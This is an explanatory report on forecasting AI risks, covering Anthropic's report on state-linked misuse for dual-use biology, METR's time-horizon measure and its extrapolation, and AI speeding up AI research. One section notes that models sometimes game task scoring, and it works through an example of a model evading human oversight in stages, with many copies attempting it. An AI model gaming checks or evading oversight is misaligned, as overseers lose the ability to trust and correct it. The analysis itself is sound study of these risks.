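Weber's reading makes more sense given what he already believed. He told the newspaper that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. Reasonable people who start with different beliefs about how common weapons programmes are can be alarmed to very different degrees by the same five cases. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 1,000 dual-use projects serve a weapons programme, and that an investigator finds warning signs in 90% of those and in 10% of the innocent ones. The investigator would flag 18 weapons projects and 98 innocent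 ones, so a flagged project would have about a 16% chance of serving a weapons programme. If 200 of the 1,000 projects served one, the chance would be 69%.

Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, partly to protect scientists who may have done nothing wrong. A social media user quoted in The National (2026) complained that the company's claims "cannot be verified", which is largely true of the details. Weber and Monarez reviewed the report before publication, but that is different from examining the conversations behind it.

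The timing also raised suspicion that the announcement was meant as publicity. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public, and that one of its researchers had announced two days earlier that he was resigning over safety. But the company also admitted that Claude had helped with work of this kind, sometimes with no obstruction from the filters, which seems to weigh against that suspicion.

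### Five cases are not a rate

The five cases over eight months can't be used to calculate a rate of misuse, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and novel and said they were not typical. It also has not published how many suspicious projects it looked at, or how many it probably missed.

If Anthropic detects and publishes a share $d$ of all such projects on its platform, then $n$ published cases imply a true number of about

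$$\frac{n}{d}.$$

With $n=5$, the true number is ten if $d$ is 50% and 100 if $d$ is 5%. Nobody outside the company has a good basis for choosing between these, and the company may not have one either. The formula also estimates only how many projects look suspicious, and anywhere from zero to all of the five could be actual weapons projects.

Another figure comes closer to a rate because it covers a defined group over a defined period. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. But "some" could mean three or fifteen, and multiplying 35 by twelve would not give an annual total, because a research project usually lasts many months and would be counted in several monthly searches.

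Comparing one threat report with the next will be just as hard. If there are always 100 such projects and Anthropic's detection improves so that it finds ten instead of five, the published number will double even though the real number hasn't changed. A fall could also be misleading if users moved to a competitor's model or to one they could download. To measure a trend, the company would have to repeat the same search on a comparable sample and publish the size of that sample.

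Since September 2026, these cases have provided good evidence that some scientists with state ties are interested in using American frontier models for research with military potential. It is still unknown how common such work is, how often it leads to a weapon, and how much it changes the annual chance of an epidemic. The available estimates of that change still come from surveys and models.

### The MI5 warning

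An intelligence agency may have evidence about intent that an AI company lacks. In his annual speech on 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, the director general of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, said his greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists would use it to develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens (Reuters, *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK*, 2026). CNA's headline on the warning was *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre (Khanna, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, 2026).

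McCallum said MI5 had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. This shows that some people with violent aims do turn to AI for help. But news accounts of the speech mention no biological plot, and a "greatest concern" need not be a likely event, since people can reasonably worry most about something improbable if it would be bad enough.

The MI5 warning and Anthropic's report also don't confirm each other, although they appeared within five weeks of each other and sound similar. McCallum was talking about terrorists. Anthropic's cases involved professional scientists, most of them with links to states, and Anthropic did not accuse any of them of terrorism.

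*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports on a poll in which the Institute for Security and Technology questioned over 100 specialists in national security. About 70% thought that AI already raised the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would do so within two to three years. Because the figure combines these two views, it doesn't show how many think the risk has already risen. Respondents thought the main threat was a lower barrier for less-skilled actors, including states. Laboratory trials have so far found the least support for a claim close to this one.

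### Novices and trained scientists

Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from treating two claims as one and taking evidence for either as evidence for both. The first is that AI will let many novices do what only a few people can do now. The second is that AI will make trained scientists faster or better at work they can already do.

The trials test the claim about novices fairly directly, and so far they support it for desk work but not for laboratory work. None of Anthropic's five cases involved a novice, but this is only weakly reassuring, because a company looking for novel cases would probably leave out an amateur who openly asked for a weapon and was refused. Anthropic itself treats open malice as a sign that the user isn't very sophisticated.

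There is much less evidence about trained scientists. Controlled trials have concentrated on novices, so most of the evidence on scientists consists of specialists' impressions and a few cases. The practical-skill objection is also weaker for scientists, because they already have the skill, the laboratory and the colleagues, so AI would mainly save them time.

How much time depends on what AI speeds up. If a share $f$ of a project is desk work, and AI makes that part $s$ times as fast, the project takes

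$$(1-f)+\frac{f}{s}$$

of its original time. Suppose 30% of a ten-year project is desk work and AI does it ten times as fast. The project still takes 7.3 years. This is the arithmetic behind Jetelina's view that the cases in Anthropic's report amounted to "sped-up knowledge", which doesn't get round the demands of the physical world. But if better designs also meant fewer failed experiments, and so halved the laboratory work, the project would take only 3.8 years. Kaelber expects something like this, with smaller teams and budgets achieving more as a larger share of designs work when someone tests them.

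Novice attackers and state weapons programmes also differ in intent. A novice must want to kill strangers, and few people do. A scientist in a state programme doesn't need that intent and may not even know the programme's purpose. The government decides whether to pursue biological weapons, and a chatbot is unlikely to make it want them if it didn't already. AI would therefore mostly change how quickly a state programme advances or how good its results are. Whether that makes an attack more likely depends on why the government wants the weapons and what deters it from using them.

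Faster research on dangerous pathogens also carries a risk of accidents, separate from the risk of an attack. Anthropic notes that one of the projects it found could lead to a costly laboratory accident.

Safeguards for novices and scientists also differ. Filters that refuse dangerous requests suit novices, who have few good reasons to make them, but suit scientists badly, because the same question may come from a drug company or a weapons laboratory. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its models' strongest biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, and Weber also wants only trusted researchers to have access.

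Kaelber doubts that stronger safeguards on frontier models would limit biological threats as much as they would limit cyberattacks, because the most important AI tools for biological design are not chatbots. According to Bettelheim and Owens, researchers from several universities complained that developers often release these specialised tools without basic safety checks. If Kaelber is right, restricting Claude would do more to stop amateurs than to slow a competent laboratory.

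### What would change minds

People who doubt the threat from novices should reconsider if someone repeated the laboratory trial with current models and the success rate rose severalfold. Video guidance would be especially useful to test, because the earlier participants relied heavily on YouTube. If a trial large enough to detect a doubling of the success rate again found no benefit, people who fear a wave of amateur attackers should lower their estimates of the risk, at least until the models improved.

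Researchers would need to test experienced biologists, not novices, to settle the argument over trained scientists. They would compare the biologists' work on a harmless project with and without AI, measuring time at the bench and failed experiments as well as the quality of the written plan. If AI saved time only on desk work, the result would favour Jetelina's reading. A large drop in failed experiments would favour Kaelber's and would be hard for Wilke and Bellamy to dismiss.

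Evidence about intent will probably have to come from governments. If prosecutors showed in court that a group had got further with AI than it could have without it, that would be stronger evidence than another record score on a virology test. If investigators traced Anthropic's five projects and found that they produced only vaccines and painkillers, Weber's description would look badly overstated. Auditors could test the belief that existing controls are enough, without waiting for an attacker, by checking whether suppliers turn away the customers they are supposed to refuse.

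## How is progress in coding turned into a forecast of autonomy?

Researchers can run laboratory trials to test whether AI helps novices with biological work, but they have no comparable trial for loss of control. Forecasts of loss of control rely instead on autonomy, meaning how much a model can do without human direction. The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes successfully in half of its attempts. METR, the non-profit that examined Mythos 5.1, plots each model's time horizon against its release date. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who said that many people first encountered the argument that AI "will be a big deal" through this benchmark.

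A model that can manage only five-minute tasks needs someone to direct it every few minutes, but one that could finish a month-long project might carry out a long plan with nobody watching. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles at a steady rate, forecasters can extend the trend to estimate when models will be able to finish month-long projects.

### How METR measures a time horizon

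*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR first pays skilled programmers and specialists in machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five.

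METR's early 2026 set had 228 tasks. The shortest are simple questions that people answer in seconds, and the longest, such as fixing the control program of a four-wheeled robot, take people about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR lacked usable human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks, typically six to eight times each, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The logarithm makes every doubling an equal step, so going from one minute to two counts the same as going from ten hours to twenty. The curve is

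$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In words, the odds of success depend on how the model's horizon compares with the length of the task. When $t$ equals $h$, the two logarithms cancel and $p$ is exactly one half. METR finds the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the model's passes and fails, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

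The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is

$$h\times\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model has a horizon of 27 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6, roughly the slope that METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply. The curve gives it an 88% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 54-hour one. Its 80% horizon is only about 2.7 hours.

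### What 27 hours means

The 27-hour figure comes from METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It is the update's highest time horizon for a public model on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, or more than three working days of skilled human labour.

The 27 hours describe how hard the task is, not how long the model works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

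The model's chance of success can also be far from even on a particular 27-hour task. On tasks close to its horizon of a little over two hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all fails, compared with about 60% if every attempt had been an independent draw from METR's curve. A model's failures therefore depend a great deal on the kind of task, and trying again often won't help.

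The people METR times are also new to the project. An employee who already knew the code would probably finish sooner, so a 27-hour horizon would represent less than 27 hours of that employee's work.

Some work needs much higher reliability than 50% or 80%. With the same invented slope, the curve would put the 98% horizon of a 27-hour model at about two and a half minutes. That estimate is unreliable because the curve is weakest at its ends. In a January reply to critics for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa says he thinks measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, more than METR's whole set of 228.

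A model's time horizon depends on the kind of task as much as on the reliability required. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa reports that horizons are fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. He estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

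### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the resulting trends, and the last column of the table below converts them into growth per year.

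| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Yearly growth, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not rerun the oldest models on the revised tasks, so the first row still uses their old results.

The November update's doubling time is about 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is much shorter than the original seven months, but longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models from 2024 onwards. The new tasks alone could explain the increase from January's figure, so it is not good evidence that progress slowed during 2026.

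The estimated rate of progress can depend greatly on which tasks are used. With its old task set, METR estimated a horizon of 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 138 minutes for GPT-5, a 16-fold rise in about 21 months. With the revised set, the estimates for the same two models were 3.6 and 214 minutes, a 59-fold rise. This shortened the implied doubling time from about 5.2 months to 3.6. METR thinks the revised set is better overall but has a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had also measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks.

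Better data would be less help in choosing the period. A trend that starts in 2019 includes more models and is steadier, but most of those models predate current training methods. Starting in 2024 captures current methods but leaves far fewer models, so one unusual release can change the slope. Recent data deserve more weight if whatever sped up progress in 2024 is still having an effect, and the longer trend deserves more if the speedup was a one-off gain.

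### Extending the line

Once forecasters have a starting horizon and a doubling time, they can calculate a future horizon as

$$H(t)=H_0\times 2^{t/D},$$

where $H_0$ is the horizon today, $t$ is the number of months ahead and $D$ is the doubling time in months. From 27 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives

$$27\times 2^{12/3.6}\approx 270 \text{ hours}$$

after a year. A doubling time of seven months gives about 90. After two years the figures are roughly 2,700 and 290 hours, so one forecaster expects models to do tasks that take a person well over a year, and the other expects tasks of less than two months.

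In its original paper, METR extended its trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and projected that this would be reached in 2030. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours in about September 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and by mid-2028 even if it doubled every seven months.

An error in today's horizon affects the forecast less than an error in the doubling time. If the true starting figure is 13.5 hours instead of 27, every date on the faster trend comes one doubling, or 3.6 months, later. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with every year of the forecast. Kwa defends the method partly for this reason, since its main purpose was to estimate the slope rather than any one model's exact horizon.

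All these calculations assume that the doubling time stays fixed. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argued that it would probably lengthen again in 2026 or 2027. The essay attributed the recent burst of progress to companies' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. This expansion took little extra computing power while reinforcement learning was a small part of their budget, but it would not stay small for much longer. METR's November figure shows no return to a seven-month pace so far, though a trend fitted to many models would be slow to reveal a change.

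The doubling time could also keep shrinking, particularly if AI speeds up AI research, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think is already happening. Kwa sees a good argument for eventual growth faster than exponential, because an AI that could do anything people can do would have no upper limit on its horizon. If each doubling takes a fraction $r$ of the time of the one before, the total time for endlessly many doublings is

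$$D(1+r+r^2+\dots)=\frac{D}{1-r}.$$

If the first doubling of the horizon takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after three years, or after six years if each takes 5% less. The data so far can't reliably distinguish between changes this small. According to Kwa, a similar assumption in one well-known forecasting model can move the predicted arrival of fully automated coding anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

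### Tasks without a clear score

A long project usually includes decisions that no program can grade, such as choosing what to work on, noticing that an approach isn't working and judging whether the result is good. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer at once, which is one reason models have improved so much at code and mathematics. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the measures it examined, all concentrated in those two areas, and warned that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

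METR tested this more directly in its November update. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation, where the aim is to improve a measurable result such as a program's speed. Models were weaker on work that is hard to score, though they were improving there too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

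These results weaken the inference that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do 27 hours' worth of independent research, because designing a good evaluation is ordinary work for METR's own staff. They don't show that models will continue to lack judgement, which may be improving on a similar curve from a lower starting point. Two kinds of task are too few to estimate a doubling time. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is often sceptical of forecasts of fast AI progress, welcomed the new tests but said much more work was needed.

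A model's time horizon gets harder to measure as the model improves, because once it passes most of the longest tasks, few remain that can show its limit. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate from about 14 hours to 8 or 20. By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks.

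Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive and slow. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000 and takes four weeks of full-time work. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would cost at least $800,000, not including the cost of writing the tasks. If models' horizons double every 3.6 months, they will have grown noticeably by the time the people finish.

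Kwa also points out a difficulty that money doesn't solve. AI companies can train their models on any task that a computer can grade. METR therefore has to invent gradable tasks that are more realistic than the companies' own training material, or its results will overstate the models' abilities.

### How well does the measure stand up?

Some criticism concerns the shape of the logistic curve. Alexander Barry, who examined the statistical choices for METR (2026) in March, changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter, which pushes its 50% point towards longer tasks.

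Barry found that fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. METR had also just corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated some of these horizons by a smaller amount. Barry considered the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than either the choice of curve or the mistake. The confidence intervals already include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and most of the alternative estimates fell inside them.

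Nguyen and Fithian question whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same gain in ability. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty rises with the time it takes a human, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method mostly changes the horizon estimates for models of the GPT-4 era and hardly changes those for the strongest models. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

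Their more serious warning is that nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with task length for tasks that take people weeks. If difficulty levels off again, horizons could jump from a week to two months with little real improvement. If it rises steeply, a large improvement would look like stagnation. The formula for $H(t)$ includes neither possibility.

Another weakness is that the human times are noisy. Barry estimated that about 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through the calculation and included failed human attempts. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

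The doubling time is so steady because the trend is fitted to the logarithm of the horizon. If METR has underestimated every human time by half, every horizon doubles, which moves the whole line up without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the error is proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones. ErnestScribbler could not rule this out, because METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest programmers. If so, the long tasks would take typical professionals longer than METR recorded, and real progress would be faster than reported. Barry describes the opposite error. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, which would exaggerate the newest models' horizons.

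### Test tasks and real work

The most consequential objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their staff use AI. One projection for September 2026 gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than projected.

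The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation at 80% success, whereas METR measured its similar figure of 27 hours at 50%. The highest 80% horizon METR had measured by May was 3 hours and 6 minutes, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That is about 15 times OpenAI's internal figure. The comparison is rough because the models and dates differ, but it suggests that much of Naam's gap comes from the extrapolation rather than from METR's test.

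A 15-fold gap is still large. Critics have replied to Naam that some of the workplace tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and that Anthropic may be ahead of the other two companies. METR doesn't deny such a gap. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when an automatic check does. Kwa adds that halving the number of times a person has to step in doesn't halve the person's work, because the remaining failures are probably more complicated.

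A forecast of autonomy depends on whether the gap between the test and real work is stable. If real work stays 15 times harder than the test, progress on it lags by about four doublings, or 14 months at the current pace, and a forecast based on the test is sound once its dates are moved later by that amount. If the gap keeps growing, as Naam believes, forecasters will learn less and less about real work from progress on the test. Four months of data from one company can't settle this, and Anthropic has published less of the relevant information.

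### What the expert panel predicted

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and members of the public for predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers they gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that it would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

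METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. This had already passed the public's prediction for the end of the year and nearly reached the experts'.

The experts' figure looks like an extension of the old trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means one doubling about every seven months. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have given about 7.5 hours. But one release can double the record, so the forecast depends heavily on the date of the starting figure, and the panel happened to start just before a jump.

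Forecasters also predicted when a model would first complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Eight hours is about 2.4 doublings above 1.5 hours, so even if the experts meant the beginning of 2030, their answer implies one doubling every 18 months. The experts therefore expected the old pace to continue through 2026 and then slow sharply. They may have had good reasons, such as limits on computing power. Many may also have answered the two questions separately, without working out the growth rate that connects them.

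### Long tasks and unwanted actions

A time horizon measures how well a model does long tasks when asked, not whether it would act against people's wishes. METR's procedure also removes some evidence of unwanted behaviour, because reviewers look for runs in which a model gamed the scoring instead of doing the task and correct the scores where necessary. This makes the horizon a better measure of ability, but a model that often cheats can end up with the same horizon as one that never does.

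The tasks also contain no opponent. In METR's tests, a failed run only lowers the model's score and the next run starts afresh, but a failed attempt to evade human oversight might lead staff to shut the model down. Suppose such an attempt has five stages, the model has an even chance of passing each, and any failure exposes it. The attempt would succeed about 3% of the time. If 100 copies each tried independently and nobody reacted to the early failures, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one succeeded. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so the result depends mainly on how quickly people notice and respond.

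A longer horizon can still raise the risk indirectly. People who trust an agent with a four-day task have reason to give it more access and check on it less often, and its work takes longer to review. A 27-hour horizon is much less worrying in a company that inspects each change as the agent makes it than in one that inspects only the finished product.

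## Could AI research done by AI bring the risks sooner?

Extending a trend in time horizons assumes that the causes of the trend will keep working at the same rate. People did nearly all the research behind the early models on METR's graph. If AI now does a growing share of that research faster than people did, a forecast based on the old trend will underestimate how fast time horizons grow. Better models would then speed up the research again. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

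With faster progress, AI systems would sooner gain the biological knowledge that worries Amodei and the autonomy that worries people who study loss of control, leaving less time to prepare for either.

### How much shorter is the wait?

Suppose a dangerous ability is four steps of progress away, and each step takes six months at the old pace. The table shows how the wait changes under invented assumptions.

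| What happens to research | Months until the ability arrives |
|---|---|
| It continues at the old pace | 24 |
| It becomes twice as fast and stays there | 12 |
| It becomes twice as fast, and each finished step adds another 25% | 8.9 |
| It becomes twice as fast, but each step needs 50% more work than the last | 24.4 |
| People work twice as fast, but half of each step is computer time that can't speed up | 18 |

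The first row assumes that hiring and new computers just keep up with the growing difficulty of the research. The fourth row assumes they don't, and diminishing returns cancel the whole gain. In the last row, even infinitely fast researchers would need 12 months, because the computers would take that long to run the experiments.

Whether the feedback builds or fades depends on a simple ratio. If finishing a step makes research $s$ times as fast, and the next step needs $d$ times as much work, the next step takes

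$$\frac{d}{s}$$

times as long as the one before. Progress keeps accelerating if $s$ is larger than $d$, and slows down if it is smaller. Nobody has a good measurement of either number, so most of the argument is about indirect evidence from inside AI companies.

### Anthropic's account of its own research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

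Claude has improved most at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

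In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

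The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's in 64% of cases. The best model of November 2025 had scored 51%. However, the test included only moments when the human had chosen badly. On another 127 moments, when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would do better than the human roughly 42% of the time, which is impressive but not enough to justify putting it in charge of the research.

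Anthropic describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the research while people set the direction, or AI takes over the research completely. It thinks the second is most likely. That division of work has already run into a limit at Anthropic, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

All of this is a company's description of itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is much better evidence. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work.

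METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. In the example above, an ability two years away at the old pace would arrive in 12 months at twice that pace, about 18 months at 1.3 times, or 8 months at 3 times.

The public part of the case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's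 earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on which models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone could argue from released models alone that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace, but the argument fails once unreleased models are included. Outsiders usually can't see those models, so they may learn about an acceleration months after it starts.

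AI progress can speed up for reasons other than help from AI. Epoch AI credited the acceleration it found to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Companies could have invented those without AI's help. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

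Readers can't check the 80% figure because much of the evidence is hidden. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, and METR could still state its main conclusions freely. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw all of it might reasonably have reached a different figure.

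Data from a second company, OpenAI, give some support. The company has published how well 13 of its models, tested straight after pretraining, predict a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the models' error has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 until then. This doesn't mean that the models are becoming useful seven times as fast. Larger training runs also lower the error, so the data don't isolate the contribution of research done by AI.

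METR's finding also bears on Anthropic's policy, which sets a threshold for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says those models might already have passed the early warning threshold.

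METR's 3.6-month doubling time for time horizons already reflects some of the recent speedup, so forecasters who halve it to 1.8 months because Anthropic's research is now twice as fast would count part of that speedup twice. The faster research is a reason to prefer the recent trend to the old seven-month one, and to take seriously the possibility that the recent trend will get steeper.

### Why doubling progress takes much more than double the work

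Researchers have to become far more than twice as productive for progress to double. A model's ability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and on how efficiently the training algorithms use that power. Suppose improved algorithms normally supply a share $a$ of progress, and growth in computing power stays the same. For overall progress to double, algorithms must improve

$$1+\frac{1}{a}$$

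times as fast as before. That is 3 times if algorithms supply half of progress and 2.5 times if they supply two-thirds, which matches Cotra's rough range.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so with the same computers, improving algorithms $x$ times as fast takes $x^2$ times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's figures, that means between four and nine times as much labour. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra guesses that the labour speedup must now be about tenfold.

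Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold, which fits surprisingly well, but such reports have a poor record. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that all their work had really sped up fourfold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

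By the same reasoning, a large improvement in coding may speed up overall progress only a little. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that a 1.6-fold speedup in engineering had raised the overall pace of progress by only 15% to 20%. METR's later estimate is far higher. If both estimates were right at the time, the effect of AI on research has grown extremely quickly.

Computing power is therefore central to the dispute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ calculations to train, and outside estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan still thinks computing power is perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

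Both claims can be true, because computing power matters for finding better algorithms as well as for the final training run. The first strengthens the feedback argument, because if algorithms supply 80% of progress, they need to improve only 2.25 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. But if labour counted for 30% of what goes into discovering algorithms, and computing power for the rest, the argument would be weaker, since a 2.5-fold improvement would take about 21 times as much labour, compared with about six times on Cotra's equal split. Someone who thinks experiments depend that heavily on computing power should find METR's estimate hard to believe, or at least doubt that AI deserves 80% of the credit.

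Some algorithms also bring large gains only in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large run four times as efficient. Part of the apparent gains from research would then come from bigger computers, and progress would slow if the computers stopped growing. Davidson thinks this is a real but small objection, because companies probably measure the gains every few months and their training runs don't grow much in that time.

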